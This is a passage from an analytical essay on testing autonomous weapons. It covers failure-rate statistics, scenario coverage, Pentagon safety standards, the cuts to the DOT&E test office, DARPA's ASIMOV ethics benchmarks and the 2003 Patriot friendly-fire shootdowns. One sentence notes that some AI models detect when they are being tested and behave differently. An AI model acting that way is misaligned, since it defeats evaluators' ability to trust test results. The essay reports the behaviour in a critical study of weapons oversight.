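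| Trust | "Measure warfighter trust across operational conditions" (AI guidebook) | Soldiers' trust, compared with the system's performance |
| Human judgement | "accuracy, response time, and degree of meeting the commander's intent" (autonomy guidebook) | Scores for people and machines working together |
| The machine's choices | "Incorrect decisions" (autonomy guidebook) | A count, plotted over time like breakdowns |
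| Ethics | Effectiveness and suitability "will also be informed by" five ethical principles (manual) | One input to the verdict on whether the system works |

The autonomy guidebook separates trust, "a personal, human feature", from trustworthiness, which testers can measure more objectively. The aim is calibrated trust, which means that soldiers rely on the drone only where it performs well. Calibration can save lives, because a crew that trusts a bad detector will fire at whatever it marks. However, testers measure the soldiers' trust. People who live under the drone may distrust it because of who sends it, and better performance would not change their minds.

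Response time is an awkward measure of judgement. An officer who spends two minutes wondering whether the men beside a truck are farmers scores worse than one who approves the strike in ten seconds. A measure of accuracy may offset this, but only if the testers know who the men were. Under the guidebook, testers of machines that act without a human check that the system makes "accurate decisions without human intervention", which takes for granted that the machine should make those decisions.

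The manual's five principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The autonomy guidebook acknowledges that they have "no clear and established standards for implementation, testing, or evaluation", a gap that ethical benchmarks are meant to fill. It also describes a dilemma in which commanders urgently want a system that could save lives in an upcoming operation, but nobody has tested it in some of the expected conditions and it has already misbehaved several times. The guidebook leaves open whether they can ethically use it.

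The AI guidebook says bluntly that accountability for using an AI-enabled system "is not a T&E function" (T&E is test and evaluation). Testers can tell leaders about the risks, but somebody else has to answer for the decision. The guidebook doesn't address who answers for the harm, but at least the omission is explicit, so nobody should mistake a test report for an answer to that question.

### What a run without failures proves

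Suppose the drone makes n trial attacks and none of them goes wrong. If its true rate of wrongful attacks is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers calculate the p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After 300 clean attacks, the bound is one in 100. The drone may be much better than that, but if it were any worse, a run of 300 clean attacks would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening.

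The drone's requirement allowed one wrongful strike in 200. The surer the buyer wants to be that the drone meets this requirement, the more test attacks it must complete without a wrongful strike.

| Confidence required | Clean attacks needed | Chance that a drone exactly at the limit passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 322 | 20% |
| 90% | 460 | 10% |
| 95% | 598 | 5% |
| 99% | 919 | 1% |

The autonomy directive requires only "sufficient confidence", so the officials who pick a row from this table decide how often an unsatisfactory drone passes. A strict row can also delay a good drone. One that errs once in 1,000 attacks, five times better than required, has about a 45 per cent chance of making at least one error in 598 trials. If it makes one, the testers need about 950 trials in total, with no second error, to show the same reliability at the same confidence. An army that is losing soldiers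 while it waits for the drone could reasonably argue for accepting 80 per cent confidence.

Very small failure rates are impractical to demonstrate by testing. To demonstrate the airliner standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without one, which would take a thousand drones flying day and night 342 years.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars were as safe as human drivers. Crashes were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in America. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that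 distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

The 12.5-year estimate reflects the small test fleets of the time. At the same speed, 5,000 cars would cover the distance in three months. But a company with 5,000 cars on public roads has already released its product, and the pedestrians around those cars are taking part in the test. The equivalent evidence for a weapon comes from war, where people have even less choice about taking part.

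### When the arithmetic misleads

The rule of three is valid only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same and the test conditions match those of real use. Autonomous weapons make all three assumptions hard to satisfy.

Suppose the testers fly 600 attacks without an error over six mornings, 100 each morning, with the same trucks in the same light. If the drone's detector has trouble with low sun, all the attacks on a sunny morning may go wrong. In the extreme case where the morning alone determines whether an attack goes wrong, the testers have six independent trials instead of 600, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.5 per cent to 39 per cent. Errors can also cluster in war, because every drone in a fleet runs the same software.

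The system rarely stays the same either. The autonomy guidebook encourages frequent software updates to help commanders respond to changing threats. If an update arrived every two weeks and each needed 598 new test attacks, the drone would need about 15,500 a year. Developers avoid this by isolating safety-critical code, so that changes elsewhere need only limited testing. That works for conventional software, but retraining a neural network may change how it responds to any picture, so its earlier trials become weaker evidence. The Nimrod's 30-year record had a similar weakness because it partly described an aircraft with a different design.

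Testers find it harder to judge whether a test matches real use with machine learning than with older machines. Aircraft engineers know from physics that handling may change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they test there. The AI guidebook points out that for most machine learning, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. A very small change in an input can produce a completely different output. Standard test designs sample a few conditions and rely on behaviour changing smoothly between them, so they tend to make the software look more predictable than it is. An enemy will look for the conditions that the testers missed, and some AI models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

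The guidebook therefore recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers search for inputs that make the system fail. This is a good way to find dangerous faults, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the testers choose the hardest cases instead of a random sample.

A low average error rate can hide a fault that always affects the same people. Suppose one vehicle in 10,000 is a school bus painted army green, and the drone always attacks these buses. A random sample of 598 vehicles has a 94 per cent chance of containing none of them, so the drone would probably pass the test. Its overall error rate could be far below one in 200 even though its error rate for the children on those buses would be 100 per cent.

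Reliability engineers developed their methods for parts that wear out. Software doesn't wear out, and the AI guidebook acknowledges that software defects don't follow the pattern that traditional failure-rate models assume. It calls for new measures of reliability and for keeping a system's whole reliability history.

### Who chooses the denominator

Since no programme can run hundreds of attacks in every situation, testers also report coverage, the share of listed situations they have tried. Suppose the drone's test team lists three kinds of terrain, two light conditions and three descriptions of the people near the truck. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 scenarios.

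| Terrain | Nobody nearby | Soldiers fighting | Civilians nearby | Soldiers surrendering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open desert | Day and night tested | Day and night tested | Day and night tested | Not on the list |
| Farmland | Day and night tested | Day and night tested | Day and night tested | Not on the list |
| Town | Day and night tested | Day and night tested | Day and night tested | Not on the list |

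The team has tested all 18 scenarios in its plan and can truthfully report 100 per cent coverage. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering, but the plan has no scenarios that include them. Adding six would make the list more complete, but coverage would drop to 75 per cent (18 of 24) until the team ran them.

Those trials would help. Actors could walk away from a truck with their hands up, and testers could count how often the drone broke off its attack. Someone would first have to specify what surrender looks like from 3,000 metres, and people might disagree about a soldier who has dropped his rifle but is still running. With these trials, the grid can cover part of the question of distinction, but it does not cover whether a machine should be making the decision.

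Even complete coverage provides little evidence about any one scenario. If the team spreads its 598 clean attacks evenly over the original 18 scenarios, each gets about 33, and the upper bound for any one scenario, such as civilians in a town at night, is about 9 per cent.

Real grids are much larger. The autonomy guidebook estimates that the possible conditions could easily number in the billions or trillions. Even ten factors with five settings each make 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. The guidebook suggests combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between settings. A few dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings. The team could then correctly report that it had covered either 100 per cent of pairs or about 0.0004 per cent of full combinations. Testing pairs is sensible if one or two settings usually trigger a fault, but it could miss a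 fault that requires three, such as a drone that goes wrong only when soldiers surrender in a town at night.

The guidebook's list of factors to vary includes temperature, sun angle, vegetation and snow. It puts pedestrians and bystanders under "Background and clutter-related factors", along with wildlife and radio traffic. That classification makes sense for testing a target detector, and listing bystanders encourages testers to include them. Elsewhere the guidebook mentions a "crucial need to account for noncombatants". But wounded and surrendering soldiers, who are neither clutter nor a threat, are missing from the list.

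Goodhart's law, which the guidebook cites, is a good argument against requiring a fixed coverage figure. It holds that a measurement stops being useful once people are told to hit a particular value. A contractor who has to reach 95 per cent can get there by removing the hardest scenarios from the list. The guidebook praises the autonomy directive for relying on senior reviews of key decisions instead of numbers, which is the best defence of the directive's unspecified "acceptable" level of failure. The Pentagon could avoid much of the problem by publishing the scenario list along with the percentage. Critics could then see that surrender is missing from the list, which the percentage alone would not show.

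### How autonomy sets the amount of testing

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, does not estimate software's failure rate, on the grounds that historical data cannot show how likely a particular software function is to fail. Engineers instead classify each function by how much control it has and by the severity of the worst mishap it could contribute to. Together, these determine how much analysis and testing the function requires.

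| Software control category | What the software does | Work required if a mishap could kill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anything to intervene in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act | The same as category 1 |
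| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | The same, but without analysis of the code |
| 4. Influential | Gives operators safety-related information, but they need not act on it to prevent a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing dangerous | No safety-specific work |

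Whether a system counts as "autonomous" depends on who selects the target in the weapons directive, but in MIL-STD-882E it depends on whether anything can intervene before the harm occurs. A drone that selects which trucks to attack but gives an independent safety system a minute to stop each attack could fall into the standard's category 2.

Critics of autonomous weapons should welcome the standard's demand that software with more control get at least as much scrutiny as software with less. If a programme skips the work required for the most critical software, the standard classes the risk as high and a senior official has to accept it, so there is a record of who made the decision. The categories and the work each requires are also public, so anyone who thinks category 3 needs code analysis can argue for it.

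But no combination in the table leads to a prohibition. Software that could kill people without any chance of intervention requires the most work, but the programme can proceed once engineers have done it. The standard also defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* death, injury or damage, so the risk calculation excludes the death of the drone's intended target.

Adding a human operator can reduce the work required on the software. If an operator has to confirm each strike and the system has the necessary independent backups, the targeting software may move from category 1 to category 3, and nobody has to analyse its code. This makes sense when the operator has another source of information about the target. An operator who sees only what the software displays is a weak backup, and the engineers who assign the category have to notice this. Programs that only recommend targets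 would probably fall into category 3 or 4, even if officers approve their recommendations in 20 seconds.

### Testing as a safeguard, and the cuts to the test office

The case for testing as an ethical safeguard is that a principle has little force until testers can fail a weapon for violating it. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from a Washington think tank, calls for rigorous methods to check that AI and autonomous systems comply with good engineering practice and US military policy. CNAS wants the Pentagon to turn principles such as "equitability" into performance parameters that testers can assess. It also wants contracts to require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI in ways that raise new concerns, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI".

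This argument is persuasive when a trial can reveal the wrongful behavior. Before a drone is used in combat, for example, a trial with actors playing surrendering soldiers could show whether it would attack them. This works only if testers are free to include awkward scenarios and report bad results.

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983 to provide that independence. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes the embarrassments that led to the office's creation, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle. DOT&E found the Predator unsuitable and wrote Manual 5000.101.

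The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes him complaining of "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", which he believed were slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. Such delays can cost lives, but former defence officials told the magazine that although the cut might speed up fielding, it could remove critical independent oversight.

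A year later, GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the changes also affect oversight of programmes that bypass the traditional process to field weapons quickly. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, warns that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

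In April 2026, the administration proposed a further cut of two-thirds to the Pentagon's budget line for operational testing, from $336 million to $112 million (Department of War, *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1*, 2026). Total spending on research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion. For every $1,000 of that total, the operational testing line would drop from about $1.60 to 33 cents.

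These cuts reduce the number of outsiders who check test plans. They do not directly reduce the number of trial attacks, since the armed services' own test agencies run most operational trials. Under the manual, programmes on DOT&E's oversight list need its approval for their test documents, and POGO counts 99 programmes that have dropped off that list. A smaller office can still approve a plan with 100 per cent coverage, but it has fewer people to check for scenarios missing from the plan's list.

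*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was ending publication of its weapons testing reports. DOT&E's public report on the Predator listed required and measured performance side by side, so readers could dispute the office's verdict, as an Air Force general did. Without such reports, people outside the government will find it much harder to learn what the testers of an autonomous weapon counted as a failure, or whether they tested how it responds to someone trying to surrender.

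## Turning ethical principles into test requirements

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Two companies could read "responsible" in a contract and build very different machines, so officials soon began treating the principles as an engineering problem. In a May 2021 memo, the Pentagon made "Requirements Validation" part of its plan for carrying them out. Its AI office, CDAO (2022), wanted programmes to treat responsible AI "just like performance, reliability, and safety requirements". Under the 2023 weapons autonomy directive, that office and the under secretary for research must formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles.

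The AI office also wanted ordinary programme staff to draft the evaluation plans, so that experts would only have to review and adjust them. This saves the experts' time, but people with no training in ethics may be the first to decide what counts as an ethical failure. An expert reviewing their list may correct its items without noticing that surrender is missing.

### What each principle loses

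DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gives a public example of this conversion in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a call for proposals that includes a sample behaviour for each principle. The table below combines those samples with the directive's wording and adds what a tester could not check.

| Principle | What it asks for | What testers can check | What drops out |
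| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible | Personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible | Whether operators and machine took due care in a scenario | Who answers for the harm |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Records of those steps, and error rates for different groups | Bias that somebody intended |
| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit | Whether the records exist and a tester can follow a decision through them | Whether the victims' families may see them |
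| Reliable | AI has well-defined uses, and passes tests of safety, security and effectiveness within them | Failure rates within the defined use | Whether the military should use AI for that purpose |
| Governable | AI fulfils its intended function and avoids unintended consequences, and people can switch it off | Whether it detects faults, and how fast it shuts down | Harm that somebody intended |

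The "responsible" principle changes the most. In the 2020 wording, only people exercise care, and they remain responsible for what the AI does. DARPA's sample has "operators and the autonomous systems" exercise due care and omits the phrase about remaining responsible. Testers can score a machine's care even though no court can try the machine. A Defense Department official who spoke to NOTUS in 2026 stayed closer to the original, placing responsibility for lawful use with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

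DARPA's example of "reliable" is a system designed to shut down when it misbehaves, which the original wording of the principles puts under "governable". This may be a slip, but two teams could both report a score for "reliable" after testing different things.

"Equitable" converts surprisingly well into a test requirement. Suppose the truck-hunting drone wrongly marks 4 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as targets in one province and 20 in 1,000 in another, where farmers drive old army trucks. Testers can find that gap, and engineers can retrain the detector to reduce it. The requirement still needs careful wording, because making the detector worse in the first province would also close the gap.

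The table omits the question of whether a machine may choose whom to kill because the principles do not cover it. They apply once somebody has decided to build the system.

### Safety precepts and the British policy

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) was an earlier attempt to turn ethical principles into requirements. Its 36 precepts cover how managers run a programme, how people operate the machine and how engineers design it. The chapter on assurance describes the precepts as "concrete instantiations" of the ethical principles. A project that follows the precepts can cite this as evidence that it has put the principles into practice. According to the guide, this works especially well for "reliable" and "governable".

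A drone that keeps learning in flight may stop behaving as testers approved. The guide therefore bars the machine from acting on newly learned behaviour until somebody has validated it, and suggests a learning mode that people can switch off. An inspector can check for that switch. A programme that departs from a precept should document its engineering reasons, and an official with the authority to accept the risk should review them. The engineering vocabulary absorbs the ethical question here, because readers with access to that record could find the decision and dispute it.

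The guide also calls for an analysis of "ethical considerations" when a machine learns something new. Its examples are the risk of unintended outcomes, performance reliability, system integrity and traceability, all of which are engineering properties. If the drone learned that trucks are easiest to hit when their drivers have stopped to help someone, it could exploit this reliably and log every step, and a reviewer using those four examples would have little reason to object.

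Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It implements five principles from a 2022 policy: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Most of these resemble the American principles, but human-centricity has no American counterpart. The 2022 policy calls for respect towards everyone an AI system affects, explicitly including the targets of military action.

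JSP 936 relies on ethical risk assessments and on senior officers responsible for AI in their part of the ministry, rather than on an ethics score for each weapon. This avoids false precision and makes a named person responsible for the decision. Its weakness is the one Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case, where people had settled the conclusion in advance. An outsider would struggle to tell a thoughtful assessment from one done only as paperwork.

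### How ASIMOV is supposed to work

DARPA's programme goes much further than either of these documents. It aims to measure the "ethical difficulty" of a use and how ready an autonomous weapon is to cope with it. A tank alone in a desert is an easy case. The same tank is harder to judge when civilians are close by, communications are weak, the rules of engagement have just changed or the enemy is using deception.

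DARPA imagines "autonomy readiness levels" for each principle, modelled on NASA's technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s that runs from a basic idea to equipment proven in use. A weapon might be at "Responsible ARL5" and "Equitable ARL8". DARPA does not expect this programme to produce a complete set. It compares the eventual standards to the US electrical code, from which an inspector picks the sections that apply to a shed or a factory.

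A weakness of the comparison is that people disagree about what makes a weapon ethically better, whereas engineers broadly agree on what makes a radio more ready, since everybody wants it to work. Some people think that no weapon that picks its own human targets should be rated on the scale at all.

The solicitation describes a test in roughly these steps:

1. A research team breaks the five principles into behaviours that a tester can observe.
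2. A simulator generates many versions of a combat scenario, as cameras, infrared sensors, lasers and radar would see it.
3. The team's benchmark rates the ethical difficulty of each version.
4. Existing targeting software runs through the scenario. "Test ports" expose its intermediate reasoning, such as its estimate of collateral damage or its use of a no-strike list.
5. The benchmark gives the software a level for each principle.
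6. A government team checks whether the benchmark itself works.

The test ports would expose a machine's internal reasoning, as Tate wanted for staged licences. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the need with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. To learn from the crash, investigators needed to know whether the hardware had failed, the software had a defect or the designers had deliberately accepted the behaviour. Deliberately accepting it is a moral choice, but someone who saw only the collision could mistake it for a fault.

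DARPA also set numerical targets for the benchmarks.

| Measure | DARPA's example | First-phase target | Second-phase target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The benchmark can assess 800 of 1,000 scenarios, or 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | 30 of 50 nearly identical scenarios get the same score, or 60% | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | 40 of the original 100 inputs are enough, so 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 | None | To be decided |

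These figures measure the benchmark's consistency much better than its moral accuracy. A benchmark that put every weapon at level 5 in every scenario would be perfectly repeatable in the sense of DARPA's example. DARPA's formal definition is stricter because it counts how often the benchmark returns the "correct level", which someone has to know before the test begins.

### The contractors and the convoy near a hospital

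In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The contractors build benchmarks, and the programme does not fund weapons or the software that controls them. According to The New Republic, DARPA's 2024 budget request included $5 million for the programme, with $22 million to follow in 2025.

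A philosopher from a rejected team complained to the magazine that Raytheon, now part of RTX, would be working out the ethics of weapons it was going to make. The government's separate evaluation team partly addresses this concern, but a company that helps write the tests still has an advantage when its own products are tested.

Lockheed Martin's method is the easiest to follow because *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, explains it with an example. A drone is allowed to attack enemy convoys inside certain zones and has found a convoy. A hospital is a short distance to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people is to the north, and a parked taxi is to the south.

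The team starts from the claim that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so the team divides it into five claims, one for each principle, and keeps dividing until it reaches claims that evidence can support. The result is an "ethics knowledge graph", a kind of assurance case in the form of a network.

Three assessments then feed into the score. Before running any simulations, the team rates the difficulty of the convoy scenario and rates the weapon's ethical capability from its design and test records. It then simulates many variants of the mission and scores what the weapon does in each.

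For each principle the weapon gets a number and sometimes letters. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers stand for percentage improvements over that minimum. The letters record abilities beyond the law:

- **A** is for actively trying to reduce civilian harm, where the law would only require tolerating no more than a certain amount.
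- **B** is for acting honourably.
- **C** is for assurance about the justice of going to war.
- **D** is for helping soldiers with painful choices, such as what to do about an armed child.

A strength of this design is that earning letters cannot make up for a weapon's illegal use. The design also identifies who sets the baseline. However, "percentage improvements" over legality is an odd quantity. If it means fewer unlawful attacks, a level 1 weapon presumably still carries out some, and somebody has to decide how many the legal minimum allows.

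Arkin and colleagues list respect for human dignity among the relevant human rights, but none of the four letters stands for it. They also acknowledge that moral philosophy can lead to the view that all war is unethical. A pacifist would score every weapon zero, which the lawyer's definition doesn't allow.

The University of New South Wales is working with Arizona State University on the project "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". Project leader Deane-Peter Baker told ASU News that international debate had stayed general, while this project would evaluate the ethical readiness of particular systems. That change makes sense for a buyer choosing between two drones, but because it focuses on particular systems, it does less for someone who deliberately objects to all autonomous weapons.

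Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, described a possible approach to machine doubt in The New Republic. The machine would first have to recognise that it could have acted differently, and could then evaluate whether it should have. Wu thinks of doubt as something like probability, and warns that the amount of computation grows very quickly. With ten options at each of six successive decisions, the machine would have a million sequences to compare.

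No team appears to have published a score for a real weapon. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes the programme's aims but reports no results, and Arkin and colleagues do not give a score even for their convoy. The two planned one-year phases would end around now, but the second was optional and DARPA does not seem to have announced whether it went ahead. DARPA promised in 2024 that the work would be public, but it had warned in its solicitation that teams would probably need permission to publish, so the lack of published scores is weak evidence about whether the work succeeded.

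### Scores need an agreed answer

DARPA hopes that testers will one day count ethical true positives and false positives, as they do for a detector that tells trucks from buses. To do so, they need the correct label for each case. A tester can confirm that a vehicle is a truck by looking at it, but looking at the hospital in the convoy case does not establish that a label such as "attack" or "hold fire" is correct.

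Suppose 20 experienced officers and lawyers study the convoy, and 12 would hold fire. If the test team labels the case "hold fire", a drone that attacks fails, though it might have passed if the team had asked a different 20 people. A buyer would learn more from the 12–8 split than from the label, and publishing the split would let people argue about the case. The best reason for doing the exercise is that it can quickly show officers who have agreed for years that a weapon should be "responsible" that they mean different things by the word.

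An earlier DARPA programme, In the Moment, addresses choices that have no agreed right answer. It began in 2022 with battlefield triage, where medics must choose whom to treat. Researchers look for the attributes that guide trusted medics' decisions, build software to match those attributes and measure how closely it does. They also test whether other experts would be willing to delegate such decisions to the software.

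This approach tests software against a trusted person's decisions instead of a correct answer. That is reasonable for triage, since the medic and the wounded soldier largely want the same thing. For a weapon, the choice of whom to trust would hide much of the moral question, because the software could match a ruthless commander perfectly, and the people it attacked would have had no say in choosing that commander as the standard.

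ASIMOV has a similar tilt. DARPA defines its "military operational values" as the principles that guide military personnel, and considers adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme. A benchmark built on those values will be better at detecting a drone that disobeys a decent order than one that obeys a bad but legal order.

### Duties that do not trade off

Critics of ethics scores often worry that averaging lets success at one duty offset failure at another, so that good record-keeping could make up for bombing a hospital. ASIMOV partly avoids this problem by keeping a separate level for each principle, and Lockheed Martin's team avoids more of it by scoring illegal actions as zero.

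Each level's score also averages the results of many simulated missions. Suppose a drone behaves well in every variant of the convoy scenario except those where patients are crossing the road, when it always attacks. If the designers put patients on the road in 2 per cent of the variants, the drone scores 98 per cent, but if they put them there in 20 per cent, it scores 80 per cent. The designers' guess about how often patients cross the road has changed the same drone's score by 18 percentage points. Sparrow and Tate's group warned in 2018 that nobody is likely to know the right mix of situations for an autonomous system, even without an enemy trying to disrupt it.

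The compactness measure could make this worse. It rewards a benchmark for using as few inputs as possible while keeping 90 per cent of its first-phase coverage. A benchmark that handled 80 of 100 scenarios could drop to 72 and still qualify, and the eight it lost might be the ones with surrendering soldiers. DARPA's separate target of 95 per cent coverage in the second phase would limit such losses if it also applies to the compact version. It would be safer to list the scenarios that the compact version must still handle.

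Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, makes a deeper objection in The New Republic. He argues that people develop moral character by making some poor decisions and learning from them over a lifetime, and that this process is not quantitative. This would be a serious problem if the aim were to build a machine with a conscience, but a drone does not need one to avoid attacking a hospital, and testers can count how often it does so. Asaro's point works better as a warning about the score's name, because "ethical readiness" suggests much more than good behaviour in a list of simulations.

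### When a score becomes permission

An ethics level would probably soon be used outside research. DARPA points out that a technology often needs standards before people use it more widely, and considers autonomy standards "critical to wider acceptance". Arkin and colleagues want commanders to be able to deploy a weapon with "justified confidence". Once a contract requires level 5, a programme manager whose drone has reached it will see no further obstacle to deploying it.

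Supporters reply that weapons get deployed anyway, and that a contractor can satisfy an unmeasured principle with a paragraph in a brochure but loses money when its weapon fails a test. This is a good argument for using the tests to reject weapons. If a drone bombs the simulated hospital, that is a strong reason not to buy it, but sparing the hospital shows only that the drone can pass this test. The M85 study had the same asymmetry.

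People at DARPA anticipated some of these objections. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Rebecca Crootof, a University of Richmond professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that the agency did not necessarily believe a computer could capture ethics, and that it would be useful to show more definitively whether one can. On that view, a well-documented failure would be useful.

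The programme also has an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications. Its members help define the test conditions, advise the contractors and review the software's performance "from a human vantage point", but the solicitation gives them no power to stop a benchmark or a weapon. DARPA wanted the group to bring in views from outside military values, and it let teams propose principles beyond the official five. Both choices suggest that DARPA foresaw objections about whose ethics the benchmark would use. The group's advice does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also warned that a score could come to be treated as permission.

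### The principles in 2026

The five principles are still official policy, but the Pentagon's leadership has turned against part of them. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, redefined "Responsible AI" in a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The term now means models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. The memo does not mention the five principles, but it orders the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line.

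Hegseth was blunter in a speech that month. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him: "Gone are the days of equitable AI". He was attacking diversity policy, but the 2020 principle concerned unintended bias, such as a detector mistaking one province's farm trucks for army trucks. Even a commander who cares only about winning should want to know about that. The speech also leaves ASIMOV with a scale for a quality that the defence secretary has publicly rejected.

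The memo's list of "blockers" includes "test and evaluation and certification" but not ethics, although Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats responsible AI and ethical considerations as blockers. Listing testing may matter more than listing ethics would have, because the whole plan was to enforce the principles through testing. A new board can waive requirements that are not in statute, and the memo treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". A named official openly made this value judgement about acceptable error, but gave no estimate of either risk.

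Congress has moved in the other direction. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI, including its compliance with the ethical principles. Since this is a statute, the new board should not be able to waive it. A pending Senate bill defines the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so "equitable" would still count even if Hegseth deleted it.

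Written principles have not been enough. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covered an October report by Congress's audit agency, in which officials said that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. This supports the case for testable requirements, since a contractor can ignore a guideline more easily than a failed trial. But testers need their superiors' permission to run a trial, and in 2026 those superiors were calling testing a blocker.

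## Human error, human baselines and responsibility

The weapons autonomy directive lists human error among the causes of failure, next to jamming and faulty code. A tester who follows it can treat the operator as another component that can fail. This is sensible engineering, but it makes blame harder to assign when somebody dies.

### The operator as a component

Human reliability analysis developed largely around nuclear power. Engineers who practise it estimate the probability that a person will misread a dial or skip a step, then enter it in the fault tree alongside the failure probabilities of pumps and valves.

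Suppose the truck-hunting drone's software marks one civilian vehicle in 100 as a target, and an operator has to approve each attack. If the operator catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the drone attacks one civilian vehicle in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1). An operator who sees only what the software displays and has learned to trust it might catch only one mistake in ten, and the drone would then attack nine in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.9).

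This calculation gives the army a reason to fix the display or the training instead of telling operators to concentrate. It doesn't show whether any operator was at fault, because it counts the approval of a bad target the same way whether the screen froze or the operator wasn't paying attention.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

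The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a Royal Air Force board's findings. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

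The board listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending Tornado could fit them. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not display. Nobody had loaded the second, unencrypted identification code that all coalition aircraft used, so the battery could not try it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the airspace. The crew had also learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

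Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, to give themselves a second look before it fired. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement on 2 April, and published accounts of it differ.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's account. Two batteries and a command centre all mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

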